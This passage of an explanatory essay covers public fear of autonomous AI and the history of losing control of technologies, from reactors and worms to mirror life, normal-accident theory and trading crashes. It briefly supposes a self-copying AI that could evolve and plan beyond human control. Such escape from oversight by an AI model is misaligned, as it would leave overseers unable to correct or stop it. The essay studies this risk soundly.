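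An experiment by Jan-Philipp Stein and Peter Ohler avoided this problem. Digital Trends reported that 92 people watched a virtual reality scene of digital characters making small talk, after hearing one of four descriptions of it. The descriptions differed in whether people or a computer controlled the characters, and whether the characters followed a script. Viewers felt most uneasy when they believed that a computer controlled the characters without a script. Everyone watched the same scene, so the characters' appearance cannot explain the difference. But the experiment measured eeriness, which is different from a fear that the characters will escape control.

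*Stay back, clever thing!* (Liebold, Ohler and Stein, 2019) looked more directly at control. Its 125 participants interacted with a virtual reality character that they believed was a fully autonomous system assessing their personality. Both their sense of control over the situation and their beliefs about human uniqueness predicted how threatened they felt, and those who felt more threatened had a stronger aversion to the system. These responses were correlated, but the study can't show how much the system's apparent autonomy contributed to them, because every participant believed it was autonomous.

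Zhao and colleagues have the best evidence on this question because they varied an AI's autonomy separately from what they call interdependence, or how closely the AI's interests match those of its users. They ran two experiments with 400 people each, one using a shopping scenario and the other a banking scenario. In both, people believed more in conspiracy theories about AI when the AI was more autonomous, and also when its interests matched the users' less closely. Low interdependence is close to what AI researchers call misalignment, so people seem to respond to misalignment as well as autonomy.

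Their survey of 300 people also helps separate autonomy from other traits that come with it. Belief in the conspiracy theories correlated at 0.32 with how autonomous people thought AI was, so perceived autonomy accounted for about a tenth of the variation in belief. Belief had no significant correlation with how intelligent they thought AI was, so the respondents were not simply afraid of intelligent machines.

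Autonomy probably adds some fear beyond what low controllability and novelty cause. AI was equally new in every version of the scenarios, so novelty cannot easily explain the difference between them. In the survey, the feeling of lacking control accounted for only a small part of the link between autonomy and conspiracy beliefs, less than a third as much as perceived threat to society. Most respondents did not feel that AI had made their own lives uncontrollable, and the average answer was 1.99 out of 7. But that question covered only their own work, free time and family, and someone can feel in control of those while still worrying that nobody controls AI.

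None of these experiments can show that the effect is specific to robots or AI, because none of them varied the autonomy of any other technology. Researchers could test this by telling half of a group that a chemical plant shuts its own valves and the other half that a human operator shuts them. If the automatic plant frightened people more, the fear would be of things that run by themselves, including robots.

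People also give up control quite willingly when little depends on it. *How does peoples' perception of control depend on the criticality of a task performed by a robot* describes an experiment with 50 participants and a household robot. Participants felt more in control when the robot was semi-autonomous, but they preferred it to work automatically when its job was to carry biscuits. They did not want it to choose the date of a doctor's appointment, because having it do so made them feel infantilised.

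People want to keep an override on technologies well beyond robots. In older survey results from Scientific American's *What Worries People about Future Science and Tech Innovations?*, 87 percent of Americans favoured requiring autonomous vehicles to have a human driver who could take over if needed. Americans were also more willing to accept gene editing and other biomedical technologies that change human abilities if people could control what the changes were and whether they were permanent. Although an edited gene makes no decisions, the change may be as hard to reverse as a robot's actions.

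### Is the fear weaker in Japan?

The evidence is weak for the common claim that the Japanese fear robots less than Westerners do. If the claim were true, the fear might come more from Western stories about rebellious servants than from the machines themselves. Ferrari and colleagues describe a study in which Kamide and other researchers showed 900 Japanese respondents videos of humanlike robots in everyday life and collected their comments. Many feared, much as Westerners do, that people would use the robots for evil, or that the robots' presence would threaten human relationships, human identity and humanity in general.

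Comments from one country cannot show whether the fear is milder there than elsewhere. In a survey published in 2007, Christoph Bartneck compared 467 people in seven countries. The Japanese participants were less positive about robots than the stereotype suggests, and the Americans were the most positive. But about half of the participants came from online communities for owners and fans of Sony's robot dog Aibo, so we can't conclude much from the survey about the general public in either country.

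Zhao and colleagues repeated their shopping experiment with 397 people in China and 400 in the United States. Participants in the two countries differed in their conspiracy beliefs about AI, but the earlier findings replicated in both. Culture may affect how much people fear AI in the first place more than it affects which features of AI make them more afraid.

### Fear of AI compared with other threats

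In April 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published three online experiments with over 10,000 participants from the United States and Britain. People worried more about immediate risks, such as job loss and discrimination, than about an AI that threatens humanity. According to DIZH, a digitalisation programme of Zurich's universities, concern about present problems remained high even after people had read dramatic warnings about the future. Much of what worried people could happen without an AI escaping human control, since an employer can replace workers with a perfectly obedient one.

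How a threat ranks also depends on what people picture when they hear its name. Axios' *How the nuclear "dread" zone handicaps public support* (2019) describes an experiment in which people designed a low-carbon electricity supply for 2050. All participants saw the same statistics on the health risks of each energy source, but only some saw the sources' names. Those who saw the names chose less nuclear power, and the researchers estimated that dread reduced its share by 40 percent.

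That does not prove the dread was mistaken, because the word "nuclear" may have reminded people of weapons, waste or a rare disaster that the average figures did not capture well. Nuclear power has decades of accident records to compare the dread with, but there is no such record for an AI system that nobody can bring back under control. We therefore cannot judge from the ratings whether people fear such a system too much or too little.

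## Chain reactions and things that copy themselves

Nuclear power, which survey participants considered so uncontrollable, does depend on a process that can grow by itself. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons, and some of these split other nuclei. Epidemics and computer worms follow the same arithmetic. If each event causes *k* further events on average, then *N*₀ events become, after *n* generations,

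*N* = *N*₀ × *k*ⁿ

When *k* is below 1, the process dies out, however large it was at the start. When *k* is above 1, it grows until it runs out of material or something lowers *k*. After a thousand generations, a thousand events will have dwindled to almost none if *k* is 0.99, but grown to about 21 million if *k* is 1.01.

Time in the formula is measured in generations, but people have to act in seconds or days. Whether they can control the growth therefore also depends on how long a generation lasts compared with the time they take to notice a change and respond.

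### Why a reactor leaves time to intervene

Suppose that *k* in a reactor rises to 1.001, and that each neutron causes the next fission after 0.0001 seconds. There are then 10,000 generations in one second, and 1.001 multiplied by itself 10,000 times is about 21,900. BRIN, Indonesia's national research agency, uses the same example in its teaching slides and rounds the result to 22,000. At that rate, a reactor running at 1 megawatt would reach 22,000 megawatts within a second, which is about the capacity of the Three Gorges Dam. A real reactor would destroy itself before reaching that power, and no operator could prevent it.

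Reactors are controllable because a few neutrons arrive late. When uranium-235 splits, more than 99 percent of the neutrons, called prompt neutrons, come out at once. The other 0.65 percent or so come from fragments of the nucleus that decay afterwards, with an average delay of about 13 seconds. If *k* is 1.001, prompt neutrons account for only about 0.994 of it. A chain of prompt neutrons alone therefore dies out, and the power can rise only as fast as the late neutrons arrive.

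According to *Lecture 17 notes*, from an engineering course at Brigham Young University, power at this *k* takes 83 seconds to grow by a factor of 2.7, rising only 1.2 percent each second. The 83-second figure is simplified because it uses a single average delay for all the delayed neutrons. A calculation that treats the faster and slower groups separately gives about 55 seconds. Either time is long enough to move control rods, which absorb neutrons, into the core, whereas the same growth would take a tenth of a second with prompt neutrons alone.

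All this holds only while *k* exceeds 1 by less than the delayed share. When *k* is above about 1.0065, prompt neutrons alone can sustain the growth. Engineers call a reactor in this state prompt critical, and course notes at nuceng.ca (2004) attribute the explosion of the Chernobyl core to this kind of power rise.

### What went wrong at Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, the operators of Chernobyl's fourth reactor were testing whether a turbine could keep driving coolant pumps while it slowed to a stop. The power had dropped much lower than they planned, and xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons, was keeping it low. They withdrew many of the control rods to compensate. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*, they stabilised the reactor at about 200 megawatts of heat, and later calculations showed that the equivalent of eight rods remained in the reactor,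 when the rules required at least 15. The operators probably didn't know this, because the computer that calculated the number took 10 to 15 minutes per cycle and was some 50 metres from the control console.

Steam made the situation unstable. In this type of reactor, the RBMK, the cooling water absorbs some neutrons, so *k* can rise when water boils away. The extra power then boils more water, which raises the power further. According to the design documents, boiling would lower *k* instead. Raising reactivity, the measure of how far *k* is from 1, by the delayed share is enough to make a reactor prompt critical. After the accident, analysts calculated that a complete loss of coolant could raise it by four to five times that amount.

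The emergency shutdown could also speed up the reaction before slowing it. Each rod had a length of graphite below its absorbing part. When a fully withdrawn rod started to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of its channel and briefly raised *k* there. Full insertion took 18 seconds, which is fast enough for growth that takes a minute but far too slow for growth that takes a fraction of a second.

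Soviet experts initially told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that the operators had caused the accident by breaking a series of rules, and the agency's safety advisers found this plausible. The advisers retracted much of that account in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). Several of the supposed violations had not broken any rules, and engineers had known about the fault in the shutdown rods since 1983, when they found it at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief design engineer informed the other plants and promised changes, but made none. People apparently believed that the conditions in which the fault mattered would never occur.

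The advisers thought the shutdown "may well have been the decisive contributory factor", although they added that a failed pump or a burst fuel channel could have started an almost identical accident. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer, complained in Nuclear Engineering International that no manual had warned the operators that their shutdown system could do the opposite of its job. He had an obvious interest in clearing them, but his complaint fits the advisers' findings.

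The disaster resulted from design decisions made years earlier as well as from the speed of the reaction. Operators of small TRIGA research reactors make them prompt critical on purpose to produce short pulses of power, as an IAEA training page describes. These reactors are designed so that their fuel lowers *k* as it heats up, which ends the pulse before anyone could press a button. In the Chernobyl reactor's design, steam raised *k*.

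### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Reactor engineers can learn from an accident, as the RBMK's designers eventually did. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, had to consider an accident that would leave nobody alive to learn from it. Edward Teller had suggested that the heat of a bomb might make nuclei in the air fuse, and that the energy released might cause more fusion until the whole atmosphere had burned. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, called this "the ultimate catastrophe". Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports his view that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk it.

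Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation in August 1946, a year after the first test. They reasoned that a nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains at least as much energy from fusion as it loses. They concentrated on nitrogen, which is plentiful and has less stable nuclei than oxygen.

Where they were uncertain, they chose the more dangerous figure. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they collide with enough energy, and that each fusion releases 17.7 million electronvolts, the most any plausible reaction could contribute. They compared this energy gain with the main loss, the radiation that hot electrons give off when nuclei deflect them. Air is so transparent that this radiation escapes.

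Losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains was very large at first but fell as the air got hotter, reaching its lowest value, about 1.6, at around a hundred billion degrees. This means *k* was at most roughly 0.6.

A factor of 1.6 is a thin margin against the end of life on Earth, but it was not the only one. To start the process, a bomb would have had to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to that temperature, which takes roughly a hundred million times the energy the first bomb could have put into it. In a fireball that large, the electrons would also lose energy to light, which increases the margin further. Even so, the three physicists conceded that some "less simple mode of burning" might exist and recommended further work. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Livermore weapons laboratory, asked what a planet would need in order to burn. The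 oceans would have to contain twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they do now, and someone would have to set off a bomb of 20 million megatons.

Bomb physicists sometimes miscalculated. In 1954 the American Castle Bravo test yielded about 15 megatons instead of the expected six or so, because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel. An error of that size in the nitrogen figures would have exceeded the margin of 1.6, but it would have made little difference to the factor of a hundred million. The case for going ahead was therefore stronger than it appears from the smaller number alone. Few other fields allow this kind of argument, because the relevant forces were among the best understood in physics and the dangerous assumptions could all go into one equation.

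### Copies that carry their own instructions

A chain reaction stops for good once its material has burned, cooled or scattered. A bacterium or a self-copying computer program carries the instructions for making more of itself, so a single surviving copy can start the growth again.

Biologists confronted this in the early 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In 1974 he and other leading researchers asked the whole field to pause certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to proceed.

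They agreed to resume most of the work under containment that matched the estimated danger, and not to do the riskiest experiments. Some of the containment was physical, such as sealed cabinets and laboratories with lower air pressure than the corridor outside. The more original idea was to use weakened bacteria. One strain needed nutrients that it could rarely find outside a laboratory, and the bile salts in a human gut would kill it. Such a strain has a *k* above 1 in the flask and below 1 everywhere else. Any bacteria that escaped would die out, so the laboratory doesn't have to prevent every escape.

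The US National Institutes of Health turned the Asilomar principles into rules in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years. In one test, researchers gave mice *E. coli* carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, and the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. By 1982 people with diabetes could inject human insulin made by engineered *E. coli*. No known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA.

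This record would look much the same if the original danger had been small, so it doesn't show that Asilomar prevented harm. The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* had adapted so closely to life in a dish that it colonised the gut poorly even before researchers deliberately weakened it. Decades of safe work with feeble bacteria are little evidence that work with hardier ones would be safe. Still, the biologists were right to stop first, then test, and loosen the rules as they learned more, while a mistake was still likely to be small.

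On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that spread across the internet by exploiting known weaknesses in the Unix operating system and guessing passwords. It destroyed no files, and Morris had tried to limit it by having each new copy check whether the computer already had one. But an administrator could have defeated the program by faking a "yes", so he made it ignore that answer about one time in seven.

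One in seven was far too often. Computers on the network contacted each other so frequently that the copies piled up, and machines slowed until they were useless. The usual estimate is 6,000 infected computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time, though that number began as a rough guess. Much like the sorcerer's apprentice, who lacked the word to stop the broom, Morris had no way to call the program back. A friend sent an anonymous warning with instructions for stopping it, but the congested network delayed the message until it was too late to help.

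The worm was nevertheless easy to get rid of. Programmers at Berkeley and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took a copy apart and had repairs ready within about a day. Administrators could unplug a machine, restart it and close the holes before reconnecting it. This worked because every infected computer had an owner, and because the worm on every machine was the same as the one the programmers had studied.

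### Grey goo and the limits of the formula

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler applied the growth formula to a hypothetical molecular machine that builds a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds. Each machine makes one more per generation, so *k* is 2, and after ten hours, or 36 generations, there would be about 69 billion of them. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth. Bill Joy later worried about this scenario, known as "grey goo".

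Drexler added that the raw materials would have to last, and his conclusion depends mostly on that condition. *E. coli* can double every 20 minutes, and if it kept up that rate, one bacterium's descendants would outweigh the Earth in about 44 hours. This has not happened in billions of years because *k* falls back towards 1 as food runs short, other organisms eat the bacteria and waste accumulates. The formula is therefore of little use for predicting where growth will end unless we also know what will bring *k* down. To overrun the living world, grey goo would have to be far better than bacteria at finding energy and materials in the open, and nobody has shown that such a machine is possible.

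In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing didn't need free-living replicators. A factory could use fixed machines that depend on special feedstock and cannot work anywhere else, much as a crippled bacterium cannot survive outside its flask. Drexler said he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". By then grey goo had become the best-known idea in his field, and he and Phoenix thought it distracted people from the more likely danger that someone would use the technology to make weapons.

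### Growth without a goal

People can lose control of a process that has neither a goal nor a robot's body. The chain reaction in a nuclear reactor has no goal. The Morris worm comes closest to having one, because when one way into a computer failed it tried another, but it could only try the methods on a list that Morris had written. It had no body either. Drexler's replicators would have bodies, and on a strict reading would count as very small robots, but one that could not copy itself would be almost harmless.

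Populations of bacteria, like goal-directed machines, can adjust when something blocks them. Errors in copying DNA can leave a few bacteria able to tolerate an antibiotic that kills most of the others, and their descendants inherit that tolerance. The doctor then has to find another drug, even though no bacterium planned this. Evolution is a poor substitute for planning because it cannot prepare for an obstacle that has not appeared yet. The Morris worm could not evolve, but an AI system that could copy itself might be able to both evolve and plan.

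### Mirror life, and what people must know beforehand

Evolution is one reason biologists are now alarmed about a hypothetical organism called a mirror bacterium. Many of the molecules of life come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria recognise molecules largely by shape, so a mirror bacterium might simultaneously escape many of the checks that hold down an ordinary bacterium's *k*.

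In December 2024 a group of prominent scientists described this danger in the journal *Science* and in an accompanying 299-page technical report. Several of them had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal of their own research but changed their minds during the analysis, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. That makes them more persuasive than the usual critics of a technology, who seldom have to give anything up. They estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would require major advances and a lot of money.

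One reason for doubt is that a mirror bacterium could digest fewer of the nutrients around it, although some, such as glycerol, have no handedness. kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report, mentions another from British scientific advisers, who noted that reversed molecules might also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells. Nobody has observed a complete mirror organism, so both sides are extrapolating from how its parts behave.

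The *Science* group advised against making even mirror bacteria with engineered weaknesses, the safeguard that biologists had adopted at Asilomar. As the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reported, the group thought that the bacteria might escape from highly secure laboratories, and that nobody could use antibiotics on a large enough scale to stop them spreading and diversifying in the wild. A weakened strain is safe only as long as it keeps its weakness, and anyone who makes one also learns most of what they would need to make a healthy strain.

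The other remedies would not transfer well either. Delayed neutrons slow a reactor down, but nobody has an equivalent for bacteria in soil. Programmers beat the Morris worm after it had spread because they could switch off the infected computers and restart them, which nobody can do with a forest. Repair after the event also requires time between the first sign of trouble and the point of no return. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, doubt that mirror life would allow any. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, which summarises their 2026 report in Homeland Security Newswire, warns that the first successful experiment might also be the moment when containment becomes impossible.

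The remaining option is not to build it, which works only if people recognise the danger beforehand. The bomb physicists could calculate the risk, but biologists have no comparable equation for how an organism will fare in an ecosystem, and the most direct test would be to create the organism they are worried about. Researchers, funders and policymakers have responded by shifting the burden of proof. In a later joint statement, quoted by Think Global Health, they declared that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks.

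This caution would be hard to defend if it meant giving up major benefits. A permanent ban on recombinant DNA, for example, would have prevented the use of bacteria to make insulin. But most of the expected benefits of mirror biology, such as drugs that the body breaks down slowly, come from single molecules that chemists can make without any mirror organism. The scientists who oppose mirror life want that work to continue.

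Governments have begun to act on the warning. In March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. In July, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibited federal funding for creating mirror organisms, in a footnote to its definition of dangerous research. The policy is scheduled to take effect in mid-November, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). Infectious-disease experts in that article object that the policy's restrictions on other research, which extend far beyond mirror life, could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

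The American prohibition applies to federal money, so a privately funded laboratory may still try, and the policy does not restrict most purely computational design work. Think Global Health's contributors argue that voluntary restraint will not be enough either, because once the technology is feasible, it is hard to see how anyone could stop a sufficiently motivated person from using it. Others could still intervene at the earlier steps, but those are largely the same research on mirror molecules and synthetic cells that nearly everyone wants to keep. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories*, a description of a project on this problem, notes that there is still no established way to decide which of that research to restrict and which only to monitor.

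## Accidents in systems too complex for their operators

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however skilled their operators are. He looked at two properties of a system. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators cannot understand at the time. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last so quickly, and with so little slack, that a failure spreads before anyone can isolate it.

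A dam is tightly coupled, because nobody can stop the water once the wall breaks, but it is simple, because everyone knows where the water will go. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can find a substitute for an absent lecturer or reverse a bad decision next term. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow thought that any such system would sooner or later have an accident in which several small failures combined. He called these accidents "normal", meaning that they follow from the way the system is built, though he expected them to be rare.

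The parts of such a system can have different owners. In 1980 an oil rig drilling in Lake Peigneur, Louisiana, broke into a salt mine underneath, and the lake drained in seven hours, though nobody died. According to an encyclopedia entry also called *Normal Accidents*, the people running the rig and the mine did not understand how their operations could interact, and the two companies blamed each other afterwards.

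Engineers usually respond to accidents by adding alarms and backups. Perrow distrusted this because every safeguard is one more part that can interact with the rest. He wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons and to restrict recombinant DNA. Recombinant DNA has had a safe record since then, which counts somewhat against his judgement, though not necessarily against his theory.

### Three Mile Island

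Perrow built his theory around the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Just after 4 a.m., the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Water had probably leaked into the air lines that worked some of the plant's valves, as it had at least twice before. Without the pumps, the steam generators removed less heat from the reactor, so pressure in the reactor's cooling water rose and a relief valve opened to let some of the water out. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the control rods dropped and ended the chain reaction. The fuel still needed cooling, because radioactive decay kept it producing about 6 percent of its previous heat.

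Up to this point the plant had responded as its designers intended. Then the relief valve, which should have closed after 13 seconds, stuck open.

| Time after the pumps stopped | What the operators saw | What they believed | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 seconds | A light showed that the power opening the relief valve was off | The valve had closed | Left the backup valve open |
| About 4½ minutes | The water level was rising in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor | The reactor had too much water | Shut off one emergency water pump and cut back the other |
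| During the first two hours | The drain pipe below the relief valve was far too hot | The pipe always ran hot because of a small leak | Carried on |
| 74 to 101 minutes | The main cooling pumps were shaking violently | The shaking might damage the pumps or pipes | Switched off all four pumps |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | Pressure was still low although the tank had seemed full | The relief valve might be open after all | Closed the backup valve |

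The light showed only whether the valve had power, not its position. The water level reading was also misleading. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the reactor vessel had no gauge for the water around the core, because in normal operation it was always full. The operators relied on the level in the pressurizer tank. But water in the reactor was boiling, and the steam bubbles pushed water up into the tank, so its level rose while the core was losing coolant. The operators had learned never to let the tank fill completely, since that would make the pressure hard to control, so they cut off the water that the core needed.

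More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. Craig Faust, one of the operators, later told the presidential commission that he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel. As much as two-thirds of the core may have been above the water by 6:48 a.m., and part of it melted. The building kept nearly all of the radioactivity from escaping. The NRC estimates that the two million people nearby received an average dose of about a sixth of that from a chest X-ray.

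The control loop failed first at sensing, because of the valve light, and then at deciding. The operators had other evidence of a leak, including the hot pipe and water collecting in the reactor building's basement, but they explained it away or failed to make the connection. *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay on safety research, quotes Perrow: "The system caused the accident, not the operators."

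That is fair to the operators, but it doesn't show that the accident was inevitable. They had more than two hours, and closing one valve in the first few minutes would have made the accident a minor inconvenience. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins also pointed out that in 1977, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, a relief valve had stuck open and the operators had cut back the emergency water, as happened at Three Mile Island. An engineer at the company that had built both reactors warned his colleagues, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. A defender of Perrow could reply that large organisations receive many warnings and learn only afterwards which one mattered. Even so, an organisation can correct this kind of failure to pass on a lesson without redesigning its reactors.

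### An alarm that stopped when the danger grew

The icing of the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 was more purely a sensing failure. According to the BEA, the French air accident investigator, the autopilot disconnected on 1 June 2009 because the airspeed readings disagreed, and the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. No display was wrong for much more than a minute, and the pilots could have kept flying safely by holding a suitable pitch and thrust.

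Instead, the co-pilot at the controls raised the nose. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

The computers had detected that the measured speeds disagreed, but no message on the pilots' screens identified the problem. A stall alarm sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped even though the stall was getting worse. The alarm depended on readings of the wing's angle to the airflow, which the designers had programmed the system to reject whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the alarm started again. The pilots never recognised that they were in a stall.

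Airbus and Air France already knew that this type of sensor could ice up. They had begun replacing it, and had modified the first aircraft two days before the crash. The designers relied on the crew as a backup if the speed readings failed, but neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand at that altitude with unreliable speeds. The BEA criticised the assumption that a surprised crew would first steady the aircraft and then diagnose the fault. At Three Mile Island and on the Air France flight, people had to use their own judgement because of a fault that also deprived them of the information they needed.

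### Programs that act faster than their owners

On 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m. the company started a program that was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, absorbed some of the contracts at first, then began trading them back and forth among themselves. FOW's trade press report *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* describes these firms trading 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but buying only about 200 more than they sold. The selling program set its pace by trading volume, so this trading made it sell faster even though hardly anyone new was buying.

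According to the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the official account by the US stock and futures regulators, the main share indices were already down over 4 percent when they lost another 5 to 6 percent within minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and the contract's price steadied and then recovered. But many individual shares kept falling, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

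The seller's control loop failed at the deciding step. Prices were visibly falling, but the program's rule didn't take price into account, and nobody overrode it in time. The market also lacked the capacity to absorb the sale. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every trade in the contract that day and on the three days before. They found that the traders who usually stand between buyers and sellers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell.

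Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader, was deliberately distorting the market that day by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, a practice called spoofing. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his orders at times made up 20 to 29 percent of all sell orders in the E-mini market, and he admitted contributing to the imbalance. How much blame he deserves is still unclear, and Fortune (2016) notes that the exchange contested the regulators' focus on the fund's big sale. Sarao was trying to profit from price swings, but he didn't control what the other programs did, and he cancelled his orders five minutes before the exchange paused trading.

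Nobody deliberately caused the 2012 accident at Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to an old function that Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 programmers moved the code that told the function when an order was complete, and they didn't retest the function afterward. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old function, and on the eighth server that setting still switched it on.

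When the market opened on 1 August, that server started filling customers' orders and didn't stop. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 orders into 4 million trades, nearly 1,500 a second. Knight lost over $460 million.

Sensing failed before the market opened, when Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned the old function by name and nobody acted on them. After the opening, managers could see a huge position building up, but intervention failed. Knight had no automatic stop and no instructions for when to disconnect, so its engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which started the old function on those as well.

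Both cases were tightly coupled, but the remedies were fairly simple. A five-second pause helped stop the fall in the futures market. The SEC thought a check of the installation by a second technician could have prevented Knight's loss. Perrow was right that safeguards can interact badly, as the stall alarm did, but a safeguard that stops everything is easier to understand than one that has to diagnose a fault. That kind of safeguard works only if the system can stop safely, so it suits a stock exchange but not an aircraft in flight.

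### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that had very low accident rates even though they seemed likely to have frequent disasters. They studied aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets in quick succession on a short deck crowded with fuel and weapons, and where many of the sailors are very young and soon leave. They also studied air traffic controllers, who keep thousands of aircraft apart every day.

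The researchers credited habits that other organisations could copy, such as constant training and having several people watch the same operation. Even a junior sailor can stop a landing. In one often-repeated story, a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might suck it in. The ship diverted its airborne planes to bases on land until someone found the tool, and the sailor received a commendation the next day.

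The Berkeley research on aircraft carriers challenged one of Perrow's main arguments. He held that complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled systems need strict procedures and central command, so an organisation cannot meet both needs when its system is both complex and tightly coupled. The researchers saw carrier crews do both. Crews followed rank and routine most of the time, but when the pace rose, whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions.

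However, the researchers had picked organisations with good records, so their work cannot show how many others had the same habits and failed anyway. Perrow could also reply that a carrier pilot who misses a landing can usually go round again, which is a form of slack. He thought better organisation and equipment had already made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled. But this reply weakens his theory, because it means people can sometimes engineer the danger away. It is also too convenient, since nobody has a measure of complexity or coupling that is independent of the accident record, so a defender of the theory can always reclassify a system that stays safe as less complex or less tightly coupled.

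*High reliability organizations* notes that the engineer Nancy Leveson analyses the same features of accidents as Perrow but is more confident about safety. Leveson developed STAMP, the method that Barrett and colleagues apply to AI.

### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of safety in the American nuclear arsenal. The case seemed to strongly favor the Berkeley researchers' theory, and Sagan himself expected it to do better. The armed forces had discipline, money and every reason to be careful, and there had been no accidental nuclear war in almost fifty years.

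He found a long series of near misses. One night in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off a different alarm, the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving his car onto the runway.

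In another case, a safeguard created the danger. The air force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that the crew could report whether the base still existed if contact broke off. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles away with four hydrogen bombs on board. None produced a nuclear explosion. If one had, it could have destroyed the base just as the air force lost the aircraft that was supposed to check on it, which would have looked very much like a Soviet attack.

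Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the history better. He was particularly struck by how little the armed forces learned from their mistakes. Units had reasons to hide them, and commanders tended to treat a near miss as proof that the system worked. The Berkeley researchers could reply that the officer on the runway is just the kind of backup they describe. The dispute is partly about how much of the good record was luck, and the absence of accidental wars doesn't show how much. But the poor learning is direct evidence against the Berkeley view, which holds that the organisations it describes stay safe by learning from small errors.

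### What changes when the parts can learn

Apart from Sarao, nobody in these accidents was trying to do harm, and no machine had a will of its own. The fund's selling program came closest to having a goal because it adjusted its pace to reach a target, but it followed a fixed rule and would not have resisted being switched off. Neither that program nor Knight's server had a robot's body. People can therefore lose control in this way even when the machine is not a robot and has no will of its own.

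AI could make such accidents harder to understand. Investigators could trace Knight's loss to the reused setting because people had written the program and could read it. Barrett and colleagues argue that traditional methods of finding hazards work best when a part breaks, the system behaves predictably and programmers have spelled out its objectives. An AI system may learn, adapt or develop new abilities, so an inspection can go out of date even if nobody changes the code. It may also control something else, such as a power plant, while people try to control it. If those people misread the AI, they are in much the same position as the operators who trusted the valve light.

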